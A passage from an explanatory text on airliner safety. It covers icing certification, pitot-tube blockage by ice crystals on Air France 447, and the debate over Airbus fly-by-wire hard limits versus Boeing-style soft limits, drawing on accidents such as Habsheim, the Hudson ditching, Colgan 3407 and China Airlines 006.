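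Even a manufacturer that wants no approval for large drops therefore has to investigate how the aircraft behaves in them. The University of York gives similar advice for autonomous vehicles. FAA guidance allows the "means of detecting" to be either an instrument or visual signs, if the manufacturer can show that crews will recognise the signs reliably.

The US requirement applies to new designs with a maximum take-off weight below 60,000 lb or with unpowered controls like those of the ATR. The FAA exempted larger aircraft with powered controls because they had no comparable record of accidents in large-drop icing. EASA's equivalent rule has no weight limit. The exemption is understandable because a large wing collects proportionately less ice and a hydraulic actuator can hold an aileron in place. But it relies on the absence of past accidents, which was also part of the case for leaving Appendix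 C unchanged before Roselawn.

### Ice crystals in a heated probe

At jet cruising altitudes, most cloud water is frozen. Ice crystals bounce off a cold wing and so seldom build up on it, but they can enter a pitot tube. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on the loss of Air France 447, explains how the crystals block the tube.

The pitot tube contains an electric heater to melt ice and small holes to drain the water. If ice crystals enter faster than the tube can melt and drain them, they pile up inside, though no ice forms on the outside. The blockage stops the pressure of the oncoming air from reaching the sensor, so the measured pressure falls towards that of the undisturbed air, and the calculated airspeed drops even though the aircraft has not slowed down. Once the concentration of crystals drops, the heater clears the tube and the reading recovers, usually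 after one or two minutes.

A single blocked pitot tube can make several readings wrong at once. BEA gives the example of an A330 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8. If the blockage lowers the measured Mach number to 0.3, the indicated airspeed drops from 272 to 97 knots. The indicated altitude falls by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct it. The calculated air temperature rises from −54°C to −31°C, because the computers subtract too little for the heat created as the aircraft compresses the air in front of it.

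### What the A330's probes had passed

Airbus tested its probes beyond the legal minimum. Ten of its test points covered Appendix C, with added margins. Engineers supplied the heaters with 106 volts instead of the usual 115, which reduces their heating power by roughly 15%. They multiplied the water concentrations by 1.5 to 2 to allow for the probe's position on the aircraft, then doubled the result. Another 16 test points went beyond Appendix C and included rain, ice crystals and mixtures of crystals and supercooled water, under specifications Airbus had developed from 1995 onwards.

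Engineers could not be sure what to test, because scientists did not know the size and density of ice crystals above 30,000 feet precisely enough. Airbus assumed a crystal diameter of 1 mm, which BEA describes as hypothetical. Wind tunnels also could not reproduce every condition a crew might meet. In one of BEA's examples, a test calls for an airspeed of 190 metres per second but the tunnel reaches only 161, so engineers raise the water concentration by about 18% to deliver the same amount of water to the probe. An A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet flies faster than either speed, at about 237 metres per second.

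BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. All occurred between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and in 12 of them the air was colder than −40°C. FlightGlobal reported that the continuous icing envelope in Appendix C ended at 22,000 feet and −30°C. The intermittent envelope had a possible extension to 30,000 feet and −40°C, which was still below the altitudes of these events. BEA concluded that most of the reported events occurred outside Appendix C and that the certification criteria did not represent conditions at high altitude.

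The crews in these cases had little warning. They saw no significant weather radar returns on their chosen paths, although they had identified active storms nearby or below. Only three crews reported hearing or seeing what they took to be rain or ice. These conditions were harder to recognize than freezing drizzle because they left no growing layer of ice on a window. Even a crew that knew the exact limits of the probe's tests could not have checked whether the cloud ahead was within them.

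### Warnings from earlier events

Probe blockages had been a known problem for years. In August 2001, after airlines reported fluctuating or lost airspeed on A330s, the French regulator ordered them to replace one of the original probe models, a Goodrich. The most likely cause was ice crystals or water near the upper limits of the probe's original specification, which predated Airbus's additional tests. Airlines could choose between a newer Goodrich model and the Thales C16195AA, the type on the aircraft that later flew as Air France 447.

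Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in cruise in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes. Nine were in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase. Airbus and EASA continued to classify the failure as "major", on the assumption that crews would have training and a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and EASA decided not to require another change of probe. Yet BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure in the 13 cases it examined. All the aircraft had stayed within their flight envelopes, which made the risk appear to be under control.

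Thales had developed another model, the C16195BA, mainly for heavy rain at low altitude. The company compared the two in February 2009 and found that the newer one performed better in the icing conditions it tested, but it also noted that a wind tunnel could not reproduce every real condition. Air France began a program to replace its older probes in April and modified its first aircraft on 30 May. Flight 447 took off the next day with the older probes. Ice crystals probably blocked them over the Atlantic, causing the autopilot to disconnect and the aircraft to lose its stall protection.

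After the accident, EASA banned the C16195AA from A330s and A340s and allowed the C16195BA in only one of the three probe positions. But *Unreliable airspeed indication* (2011), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes another A330 that lost reliable airspeed readings south of Guam in October 2009, almost five months after the loss of Air France 447.

BEA recommended that EASA study the composition of high-altitude clouds and revise the certification criteria. The FAA's 2014 rule added ice crystals and large drops to the certification conditions, and heated probes on new airliner designs must now keep working in both. The crystal envelope is in the FAA's engine rules and uses typical sizes of 50 to 200 µm, far smaller than the 1 mm Airbus had assumed.

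Manufacturers cannot rely on detecting ice crystals and flying out of them instead of making airspeed probes that withstand them. On Air France 447, the readings from all three probes began to fall within about four seconds, so a crew that learned of the crystals from its airspeed indicators would have had no time to leave.

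## How Airbus hard limits work

An Airbus fly-by-wire airliner flies in normal law, which includes all of its hard limits, while its sensors and computers are working. After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate or direct law, which offer less protection or none. Pilots seldom notice the limits in normal law on an ordinary flight, because the limits take effect only near the edge of the flight envelope, where pulling the sidestick further back no longer raises the nose.

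### From the sidestick to the elevator

In normal law, moving the sidestick forward or back commands a change in load factor, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. To change the load factor, the computers move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tailplane that pitches the nose up or down.

Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, describe the pitch part of this method. Airbus controls a quantity called C* ("C-star"), which engineers originally defined in the 1960s as:

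C* = Δn + (V_co / g) · q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q the pitch rate in radians per second, g gravitational acceleration and V_co a fixed speed of about 240 knots. In a steady pull-up at 240 knots, a pitch rate of 1° per second adds about 0.22 g, and the pitch term is also 0.22, so the two count equally. At 120 knots the same pitch rate adds only 0.11 g, so the pitch term counts twice as much. The formula was based on a theory that pilots judge flight mainly by the movement of the nose at low speed and mainly by the g they feel at high speed. Researchers later rejected the theory, but the formula is still used to control aircraft. Airbus uses a modified version that varies the weight of pitch rate with airspeed.

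In simplified form, the computers repeat the following steps throughout the flight:

1. They convert the position of the sidestick into a target value, which they cap at the limits of the envelope.
2. They compare the target with the value that the aircraft's sensors measure.
3. They move the elevator to reduce the difference, and keep adding to the movement for as long as a difference remains.
4. They slowly adjust the whole horizontal stabiliser so that the elevator can return to its neutral position.

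When the pilot releases the stick, the target is 1 g, and the aircraft stays roughly on its existing path. The pilot does not have to trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser by hand to relieve a steady force on the controls.

This convenience removes a natural safeguard against losing speed unnoticed. A conventional aircraft trimmed for 200 knots tends to return to 200 knots. The pilot has to keep pulling to fly slower, and so feels the loss of speed through the controls. Part 25 requires this behaviour, called speed stability. With C*, if the pilot reduces thrust and leaves the stick alone, the computers raise the nose to hold the flight path as the speed falls, and the pilot feels no force on the stick.

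An Airbus therefore could not meet the ordinary rule. According to Niedermeier and Lambregts, Airbus used its protections to restore speed stability at the edges of the envelope, to show the equivalent level of safety that certification required. Boeing kept an artificial form of speed stability throughout the envelope, so it needed hard limits less.

The Airbus arrangement has some benefit for pilots. Niedermeier and Lambregts report a simulator study by Gautrey in which control laws without speed stability considerably reduced the workload on approach. In a similar study, Field found that pilots controlled their airspeed less well with these laws. The studies do not settle which method is better, but Field's result suggests that a control law that relies on low-speed protection may also make it easier for pilots to reach low speeds without noticing.

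### Load factor, pitch and bank

The table gives the main limits for the A330. The A320's are broadly the same.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | +2.5 g to −1 g |
| Load factor, flaps and slats extended | +2 g to 0 g |
| Pitch attitude | 30° nose up to 15° nose down |
| Bank angle, full sidestick | 67° |
| Bank angle, full sidestick, with angle of attack or high-speed protection active | 45° |

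The load factor limits match the strength that the certification code demands of a large airliner. The bank limit is closely related to them. In a level turn at a bank angle φ, the vertical part of the lift equals the weight (L · cos φ = W), so the load factor is:

n = 1 / cos φ

Holding height in a turn requires 1.19 g at 33° of bank, 1.41 g at 45°, 2 g at 60° and 2.56 g at 67°. The 67° bank limit is therefore about the steepest bank at which the aircraft can hold its height without exceeding 2.5 g. If it banked further, it would descend because the load factor limit would leave it with too little vertical lift.

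Normal law makes steep turns harder to hold well before the bank angle reaches the 67° limit. Up to 33° of bank, the computers supply the extra lift, and the pilot can release the stick and stay in the turn. Beyond 33°, the pilot has to pull back to hold height. SKYbrary explains that the pilot also has to keep the stick to one side, because the aircraft rolls back to 33° if the pilot lets go. The range between 33° and 67° therefore works much like a soft limit, with a hard limit at 67°.

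In normal law, an Airbus captain cannot pull 3 g, even if clearing a mountain requires it. The captain can, however, pull the stick straight to its stop, whereas a pilot in an unprotected aircraft has to judge how hard to pull. Too little may not clear the mountain, and too much may stall or overload the wing. Most pilots have never practised that judgement with a real mountain ahead, and some would stop well short of the aircraft's limits. Whether the hard limit is worthwhile depends on how often crews need the last part of the structural margin and how often they would misjudge the pull without it.

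### Slowing down before the limit

Capping the pilot's command is not always enough, because an aircraft has inertia. If the angle of attack is still rising at 4° per second when it reaches its maximum, it will exceed it. A protection therefore has to act before the angle reaches the maximum.

Airbus has published little about how its software does this, but the general methods are well known. Steffensen, Gabrys and Holzapfel, in *Flight Envelope Protections using Phase Plane Limits and Backstepping Control*, work through one of them for a simulated light aircraft. In its simplest form, the software restricts how fast the angle of attack α may rise according to how much room is left:

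maximum rate of increase = K · (α_limit − α)

With K set to 1 per second, the angle may rise at up to 4° per second when it is 4° below the limit, but only 1° per second when it is 1° below. At a constant rate, the aircraft would reach the limit in one second, but the allowed rate falls as the angle rises, so the aircraft slows as it nears the limit and does not overshoot. Doubling K lets the pilot use the available angle faster but halves the time left to deal with a gust.

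Engineers can apply such a restriction to the pilot's command before it enters the normal controller, or to the controller's output on its way to the elevator. Steffensen and colleagues point out that restricting the command preserves the controller's ability to counter disturbances. Restricting the output leaves the controller accumulating an error it cannot correct, which engineers must keep from causing trouble later. Either way, the software can hold back a pilot's input while the aircraft is still some way inside its limit. This is usually harmless, but it can matter if the pilot has only a few seconds left.

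### Angle of attack protection

The ordinary pitch law is unsuitable close to a stall because, as the aircraft slowed, a computer maintaining 1 g would keep raising the nose until the wing stalled. Airbus prevents this by changing what the sidestick commands.

Once the angle of attack passes a threshold that Airbus calls alpha-prot, fore-and-aft stick position commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. Releasing the stick commands alpha-prot, pulling it fully back commands a maximum called alpha-max, and positions in between command proportional values. If alpha-prot were 14° and alpha-max 17°, for example, pulling the stick halfway back would command 15.5°. This restores speed stability, because the pilot must keep pulling to stay slow, although the sidestick does not grow heavier as a conventional column would.

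Alpha-max is generally a little below the angle at which the wing gives its greatest lift, so the protected aircraft has slightly less lift available but keeps a margin against stalling. On the airspeed display, a black and amber strip begins at the speed corresponding to the threshold, and a red strip begins at the speed corresponding to alpha-max. Pilots normally fly no slower than VLS, a higher speed that is about 1.23 times the stall speed. At VLS the wing can produce lift of at most 1.23², or about 1.5, times the aircraft's weight. That is enough for a level turn at 45° of bank but not at 60°, which fits with Airbus's choice of a lower bank limit when this protection is active.

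Angle of attack protection has priority over all the other protections and disconnects the autopilot when it engages. According to the Airbus crew manual, as summarised in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the angle will stay within the maximum even if the pilot "gently" pulls the stick fully back. The summarised passage does not extend this guarantee to a violent pull.

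The elevator can control the angle of attack but cannot add energy to the aircraft, so Airbus provides another function, called alpha-floor. When the angle of attack becomes too large, alpha-floor automatically commands full take-off thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers. At low height with the flaps out, a voice also calls "speed, speed, speed" if the aircraft is losing energy and needs more thrust.

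Thrust matters because lift at a fixed angle of attack is proportional to the square of speed. Suppose an aircraft at alpha-max is flying just fast enough to hold itself up. If it loses 5% of its speed, its lift drops by about 10%. The computers prevent a larger angle of attack that might compensate, so the aircraft starts to accelerate downwards at about a tenth of a g. The wing has not stalled and the pilot still has control, but only more speed will stop the descent.

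The early record of these protections was good. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths. None of the accidents involved a fly-by-wire aircraft, but these aircraft made up only part of the world fleet in those years, and the count does not adjust for how much they flew. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed soon after the statistics appeared. In both cases, sensor faults had kept the protection from working properly.

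### High-speed protection

When the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed or Mach number, the flight control computers add a continuous nose-up command and reduce the effect of pushing the stick forward. The aircraft then starts to climb, or descends less steeply, which slows it down.

Steep banks make an overspeed harder to correct because the nose tends to drop. High-speed protection therefore lowers the bank limit to 45°. If the pilot releases the sidestick, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, rather than settling at 33°. The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic adjustment of the stabiliser stops. Once the speed falls below the maximum, the usual functions return and the pilot can re-engage the autopilot.

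The computers can enforce the load factor limit directly by not commanding more than 2.5 g. They have less direct control over speed, which depends on thrust, drag and the slope of the flight path. An aircraft can therefore briefly exceed its maximum operating speed before the protection slows it down, so there must still be a margin between that speed and the design dive speed.

### Certifying an aircraft that will not stall

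The ordinary stall rules assume that a test pilot can stall the aircraft. The pilot slows down until the wing stalls, shows that the aircraft gives adequate warning and recovers normally, and records the speed. Engineers then use that speed to calculate the minimum speeds for take-off and landing. An Airbus in normal law does not stall even when the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, so this test gives no stall speed.

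When a design does not fit the existing airworthiness rules, a regulator can issue a special condition, which is a modified or additional rule. Under the FAA's special condition for the Airbus A350's stall protection, the manufacturer is exempt from parts of the ordinary stall rules, but the system must prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft in any manoeuvre and protect it in wind shear and gusts. The system must also be available with any abnormal flap setting that a crew is likely to need after a failure. The manufacturer must account for ice on the wing, which lowers the stalling angle, and show that the system is reliable enough and that the consequences of losing it are acceptable.

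Test pilots still fly slow-speed tests, in which they decelerate gently until the stick is on its rear stop and the aircraft has settled. The speed at that point serves as the minimum steady flight speed. As in the dive tests, they also fly beyond the limit with the protection switched off or adjusted, up to the angle of attack that gives the greatest lift.

### Habsheim

On 26 June 1988, soon after Airbus began delivering the A320, one crashed with its angle of attack protection working. The Air France crew, carrying 130 passengers, made a low pass over the airfield at Habsheim, in eastern France, during an air show. The captain had planned to fly past slowly at 100 feet with the nose high, close to the maximum angle of attack. He had also planned to disable alpha-floor, which would otherwise have applied full thrust and prevented the slow pass.

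The aircraft sank to about 30 feet, lower than the trees beyond the runway, with its engines at idle and its speed still falling. The crew applied full thrust only seconds before reaching the trees. Jet engines need several seconds to accelerate from idle, so the aircraft settled into the forest before the engines could produce enough thrust to clear it. Three passengers died.

The French investigators attributed the accident to the very low height, the low and decreasing speed, the idling engines and the late application of thrust. The captain disputed this and said the engines had not responded properly. According to the official account, the hard limit worked as Airbus had designed it. Pulling back could not make the aircraft climb because the wing was already near the largest angle of attack the computers allowed, and at that low speed it could not produce much more lift than the aircraft's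 weight.

Without the limit, the captain might have gained a little lift by pulling up slightly more, but he would also have risked a stall at treetop height. The aircraft needed thrust several seconds earlier. Alpha-floor is designed to supply that thrust, but the crew had planned the display without it. Normal law does not limit how low a pilot may fly, so an aircraft can be well within its flight envelope and still be heading into a forest.

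### The Hudson ditching

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320 with 155 people on board, struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,750 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone survived, although five people had serious injuries.

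Losing both engines could also have disabled the protections, because the computers need electrical power. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account of the accident prepared with Sullenberger's help, explains that the aircraft stayed in normal law because the engines were still turning and the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a generator, was running. Sullenberger had started that unit immediately, without waiting for the checklist step that called for it, which the crew did not have time to reach.

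The aircraft flew at or slightly below VLS for most of the descent, and angle of attack protection, the hard limit, was active from 150 feet down to the water. The airspeed display showed the low speed, but Sullenberger was concentrating on the landing. The spoken low-speed warning never sounded, probably because the A320 gives priority to ground-proximity alerts, and 15 of those went off in the last 300 feet.

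Pilots flare just before touchdown, raising the nose to increase lift and slow the descent. Sullenberger began pulling back on the stick at about 100 feet, pulled more sharply below 50 feet, and held the stick against its rear stop for the last two seconds. The NTSB used an Airbus simulation of the last 300 feet, which showed that the flight-control system had reduced the effect of his nose-up inputs below 100 feet. Even with the stick fully back, the aircraft touched down at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, below the 17.5° maximum for its weight and flap setting.

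The NTSB nonetheless concluded that the aircraft had performed as designed and had provided the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time. This is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5° unless "maximum performance" means the most that the software allowed at that moment. The FAA writes more bluntly that the protection "inhibited the flare".

The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 feet per second assumed when it was certified for ditching. Investigators estimated that the pressure on the fuselage was more than twice the certification value, and the damage let water into the rear of the cabin.

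It is uncertain how much of this the protection caused. The NTSB had pilots attempt the same ditching in a simulator, aiming for a descent path of 0.5° below horizontal. In 11 of the 12 usable runs, they came down at between 1.5° and 3.6°, although they knew what was coming and were in no danger. Flight 1549 had come down at 3.4°. In the remaining run, an Airbus test pilot achieved 0.2° by approaching fast, levelling off a few feet above the water and slowing down there. His success suggests that lack of speed was the main obstacle. But all the pilots flew a simulated A320, so the runs cannot show how a different control law would have performed.

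Without the limit, a pilot with full back stick, no thrust and very little speed could easily have stalled the aircraft in the last 50 feet and dropped it onto the river. The protection let Sullenberger pull as hard as he liked without that risk. It is more useful to criticize the system for reducing his inputs while the aircraft was still well below the limit, when a slightly higher nose might have softened the impact.

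Sullenberger did not know the software could do this, because Airbus's training did not cover it. A pilot who knew would have had a reason to keep more speed for the flare. The NTSB (2010) recommended that the FAA require Airbus operators to teach pilots about the features of angle of attack protection that can affect the aircraft's pitch response, even in normal law.

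## Warnings and soft limits compared with hard limits

The pilot of an Airbus in normal law can pull the sidestick fully back without stalling. In most other airliners the same pull would stall the wing, so their manufacturers install devices that first warn the pilot and then resist the pull.

### Stick shakers and stick pushers

On the Bombardier Q400, a twin-propeller airliner, the warnings start with a red and black bar on the airspeed display that marks speeds too low for the aircraft's current condition. The NTSB explains that when the airspeed falls to the top of this bar, the stick shaker switches on and vibrates the control column. Airlines train pilots to respond immediately by lowering the nose and adding power, according to ABC News' *Feds*. The bar and the shaker are both advisory limits, since neither moves the elevator.

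If the aircraft keeps slowing towards a stall, a second device, the stick pusher, drives the column forward to lower the nose and reduce the angle of attack. FlightGlobal notes that the Q400's pusher is designed so that pilots can overpower it, which makes it a soft limit.

Pilots have good reason to want that ability. After a sensor failure, a pusher can force the nose down on an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall, possibly close to the ground. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) describes older designs with no off switch, whose crews had to hold the column back with great force against a malfunctioning pusher. Rogers chaired the committee of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, that produced the paper. Manufacturers later let crews disengage the pusher, using a button on the control yoke in Embraer's EMB-145 and a toggle switch next to the captain's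 knee in Canadair's regional jet.

### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Q400 from Newark, was approaching Buffalo. The crew reduced power, lowered the landing gear and set the propellers to maximum speed, and the aircraft lost 50 knots in 21 seconds. At 131 knots the stick shaker started and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the column back instead of lowering the nose. The nose rose to 19°, the wing stalled and the aircraft rolled sharply. The stick pusher activated three times, and the captain pulled against it. The aircraft crashed into a house in Clarence Center, killing all 49 people on board and one person in the house.

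The crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which made the stall warning begin at a speed 20 knots higher to allow for ice on the wing. The NTSB found that neither pilot considered the position of this switch when the shaker started. The board said the captain should have responded automatically, but his actions did not follow his training and were consistent with "startle and confusion". He also failed to recognise the pusher's forward movement as a proper step in stall recovery. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, he pulled the column fully back and put the aircraft into an unrecoverable stall.

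The stick shaker and stick pusher both worked, but their effectiveness depended on the captain understanding them. When the control column lurches forward, it feels much the same whether the pusher is preventing a stall or responding to a failed sensor. Bombardier let pilots overpower the pusher in case it malfunctioned, which also allowed the startled captain to overpower it when it was working correctly.

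With an Airbus hard limit, the same pull would have commanded the maximum permitted angle of attack, and alpha-floor would have added full thrust. The aircraft would probably have stayed in the air. But hard limits do not protect every crew that misreads a stall. Less than four months later, the pilots of Air France 447 held their A330 in a stall after a sensor problem had disabled its angle of attack protection.

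### The Boeing 777's soft limits

When Boeing introduced fly-by-wire on the 777, it wanted the aircraft to handle like its earlier, mechanically controlled ones. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe how Boeing added a speed term to the C* quantity that Airbus uses:

C*U = C* − K_V · U_err

Here U_err is the difference between the aircraft's airspeed and a reference speed, which the pilot sets with switches on the control wheel, and K_V sets the weight of that difference. The extra term gives the aircraft artificial speed stability around the reference speed, so a pilot who wants to fly slower has to keep pulling back on the wheel or choose a lower reference. Engineers keep K_V small because a large value would make the computers counteract every deliberate change of flight path to hold the speed.

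The Boeing 777 does not let the pilot trim for speeds outside its normal range. To fly below the minimum manoeuvring speed, the pilot has to hold the column back continuously, and to fly above the maximum operating speed, the pilot has to keep pushing it forward. In roll, the wheel starts to resist at about 35° of bank, and if the pilot releases it, the aircraft rolls back to about 30°. An Airbus stops holding a bank by itself at a similar angle, 33°. The main difference is that an Airbus will not roll past 67°, whereas a 777 pilot can do so by overcoming the resistance.

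The 777 gives its pilot much less help with load factor than with angle of attack. Column forces rise during a hard pull, but Rogers found no other indication that the aircraft had reached 2.5 g, and airliners do not usually carry a g meter. He suggested adding a distinct change in column force or a spoken warning at 2.5 g. For angle of attack, a mark on the display shows how far the pilot can raise the nose before the shaker starts, and the pilot must pull hard to go past that point and stall the aircraft.

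Boeing also provides a guarded switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the primary flight computers, so that the pilot's controls command the surfaces directly. An Airbus has no single switch with the same effect.

The hardware may have influenced these choices as much as philosophy did. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, suggesting that rising force works poorly as a limit on a control that moves only a short distance. An Airbus sidestick moves a much shorter distance than a 777 column, so Rogers thought Airbus might have had no choice but to use hard limits. Once a manufacturer had chosen, it had a commercial reason not to change. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that companies keep the design of their first fly-by-wire model so that later ones handle the same way. Both approaches have therefore lasted for decades without the manufacturers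 agreeing on which is better.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Supporters of soft limits often cite an accident from before either design entered service. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was crossing the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes how the autopilot compensated with more and more left aileron until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft rolled more than 60° to the right and its nose dropped. It fell from about 40,000 to 9,000 feet in two minutes before the crew regained control.

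During the recovery, the load factor reached 5 g, twice the limit load factor and a third more than the 3.75 g that the structure was required to withstand. The aircraft lost its entire left elevator, three-quarters of the right one and large pieces of the horizontal stabiliser, but the crew landed it in San Francisco.

Pilots such as Rogers cite this flight because an Airbus in normal law would have held the recovery to 2.5 g. The physics does favour a harder pull. If an aircraft flies at a constant speed V and load factor n with its wings level, the height it loses while pulling out of a dive at angle γ is:

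height lost = (V² / g) · ln[ (n − cos γ) / (n − 1) ]

An aircraft pulling out of a 30° dive at 300 knots would lose about 680 feet at 2.5 g and 380 feet at 3.75 g, so a crew starting the pull 500 feet above the ground would survive only at 3.75 g.

The China Airlines crew had more room than that, levelling off with 9,000 feet to spare. Suppose the 747 was diving at 60° and 400 knots when the pull-out began. It would have lost about 1,700 feet at 5 g and 4,100 feet at 2.5 g, so a pilot limited to 2.5 g would have needed another 2,400 feet but still recovered, probably with less damage to the tail. The accident proves that a 747 can survive 5 g, but it is weaker evidence that the crew needed 5 g. They had no g meter, so they may not have chosen that figure.

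In a simulated upset described in Rogers's paper, the pilot of a Boeing 727 simulator pulled between 3.5 and 4 g to recover, lost more than 5,000 feet and ended up less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With so little height left, a hard limit of 2.5 g would have made a crash more likely.

John Lauber, the head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, objected to starting the account with the dive. He told Evans that on an Airbus A340 the low-speed protections would have disconnected the altitude hold as the aircraft slowed, letting it descend to keep its speed and preventing the upset. He said the Airbus design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations that only a pull beyond 2.5 g could fix. Rogers replied that Airbus's own software includes a law for abnormal attitudes, which would be pointless if the aircraft could never leave its normal envelope. Severe wake turbulence, for example,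 might push it outside that envelope.

### How much structural strength is left

A lightly loaded aircraft may be able to take more than 2.5 g without damage, because the wing has less weight to support. Rogers tried to estimate how much more for an A320. At its take-off weight of 169,750 lb, a 2.5 g pull requires 424,375 lb of lift, and adding the 50% safety factor gives about 636,600 lb. If the wing could carry the same total lift after burning off fuel, then at 130,000 lb it could withstand:

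n = 636,600 / 130,000 ≈ 4.9 g

Rogers acknowledged that this might not hold in practice. A senior Airbus engineer had told him that no engineering analysis supported the 4.9 g figure, and the certification code requires only about 3.8 g at any fuel load. Other loads also matter besides total lift. Engines, seats and their mountings don't get lighter as fuel burns, so they pull on the structure almost twice as hard at 4.9 g as at 2.5 g.

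He therefore recommended research into a load factor limit that varies with the aircraft's weight, speed and balance. An Airbus could then exceed 2.5 g whenever its structure was strong enough. Such a limit would reduce the need for an override, but the software would need the aircraft's weight, which crews can enter incorrectly.

### Situations the designers missed

The broader argument for an override is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Rogers gives three examples in which they did not.

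- In September 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and aquaplaned. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, Airbus had made it available only when sensors detected weight on both main wheels. The sensors did not register the touchdown at first, so the crew could not slow the aircraft, and it ran off the end.
- The F-16 fighter entered service with hard limits that rested on an incomplete prediction of its behaviour. In flight, pilots found a deep stall that the designers' calculations had not revealed, and the flight-control system left them too little control to recover. Their only option was to eject until the manufacturer added a manual override.
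- On the Airbus A300, a monitor reset the cockpit displays if the roll rate appeared to exceed 40° per second, because the designers assumed the aircraft would never roll that fast. One did during an upset, and its pilots temporarily lost all their displays.

These three examples show how a hard limit fails when its designers' assumptions about the world are wrong. They do not show that an airliner's angle of attack or load factor protections are too strict, because none of the three systems was one of those protections. At Warsaw, the sensors were measuring correctly and the crew knew they were on the ground, but the software could not take the crew's knowledge into account. Airbus later changed the system to extend the speed brakes slightly when it detects weight on one wheel, which presses the aircraft onto the runway, but still gave pilots no manual override.

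Rogers has another objection to limits that protect an engine's service life or hold down a company's costs. At least one airline had limited its A319 engines to 22,000 lb of thrust, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500 lb and the engines could physically produce 30,000 lb. In simulator tests at United Airlines, crews flew an A320 through wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground, using two engine models about 10% apart in thrust. The stronger engine reduced the average height loss from 495 to 395 feet in one wind pattern and from 185 to 120 feet in another.

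McDonnell Douglas set a normal maximum thrust on the MD-90 but let pilots exceed it by pushing the throttles through a bar, which gave them more than 30,000 lb. A soft limit suits this purpose well. A boundary that protects the engine should give way much sooner in an emergency than one that prevents a stall, because a worn engine costs the airline money while a stall can kill everyone on board. However, Rogers notes that high thrust settings can make an A319 hard to control under some conditions.

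### An override button for load factor

Rogers thought the ideal system would give pilots the maximum permitted performance with a simple pull on the sidestick, as an Airbus does, but let them exceed that limit if they chose. He suggested a button on the stick that would raise the load factor limit from 2.5 to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with another.

Lauber replied that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall." That risk depends on speed. Below the corner speed, the wing reaches its maximum angle of attack before it can produce 2.5 g, so raising the load factor limit has no effect unless the button also relaxes the angle of attack protection, and then the aircraft may stall. The button would help only at higher speeds, and a pilot about to hit the ground would have to know whether the aircraft was flying fast enough.

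Lauber also pointed out that pilots would need training in how to use the button, and that no data existed on which to base that training. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers. Few have felt anything close to 2.5 g, so hardly any could judge when 3.5 g was worth the risk. He compared Airbus's limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot can without them, but Rogers answered that pilots can switch the anti-skid off.

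The Colgan accident gives some support to Lauber. The captain had a simple, well-rehearsed response available and did the opposite. A button that requires a deliberate press is harder to misuse by reflex than a column that yields to a strong pull, but a pilot would take longer to find it in the few seconds when it could help.

### Terrain escape in the A330 and the 777

Rogers's committee itself measured an advantage for hard limits in the few seconds that decide whether an aircraft clears a mountain. When a ground-proximity warning sounds, the pilot of a conventional airliner applies full thrust and raises the nose at about 3° per second to between 15° and 20°. The gentle rate helps avoid overstressing or stalling the aircraft. The pilot then has to hold the nose at the angle where the stick shaker just begins, which is difficult because the speed and the force on the column keep changing.

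An A330 pilot pulls the sidestick fully back and applies full thrust, and the computers find the best permitted load factor or angle of attack. The speed brakes retract automatically. On the 777, Boeing's procedure was for the pilot to raise the nose briskly to 20°, retract the speed brakes by hand and use the mark on the display to avoid stalling.

To compare soft limits with hard limits, the committee flew simulated terrain escapes in an A330-200 at Airbus's test centre in Toulouse and a 777-300 at Boeing's in Seattle. Its pilots flew some escapes with a fixed control input and others by adjusting their inputs to reach a target. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage in the fixed-input runs. In the runs with a target, the pilots reached it faster and more consistently in the A330.

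The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more g, so it spent less time below the height at which the escape began, but it did not necessarily lose less height. In both aircraft, a hard pull gave better results than the conventional pitch rate of 3° per second. The A330 pilots needed no special training to use full back stick and ran no greater risk of exceeding the limits.

A calculation shows why the slow pull costs so much. At 300 knots, raising the flight path by 3° per second adds only about 0.8 g to level flight. The differences are large in the 30° dive considered earlier:

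| Pull-out from a 30° dive at 300 knots | Height lost |
|---|---|
| Steady 3° per second | About 1,300 ft |
| Steady 2.5 g | About 680 ft |
| Steady 3.75 g | About 380 ft |

Going from the cautious pull to 2.5 g saves roughly twice as much height as going from 2.5 to 3.75 g, and the second step uses up the whole structural margin. That second step saves 300 feet, but the aircraft in this example descends at about 250 feet per second, so a pilot who hesitates for 1.2 seconds before pulling loses the same amount. A limit that lets pilots pull immediately, without worrying about the wings, can therefore save more height than the extra g would.

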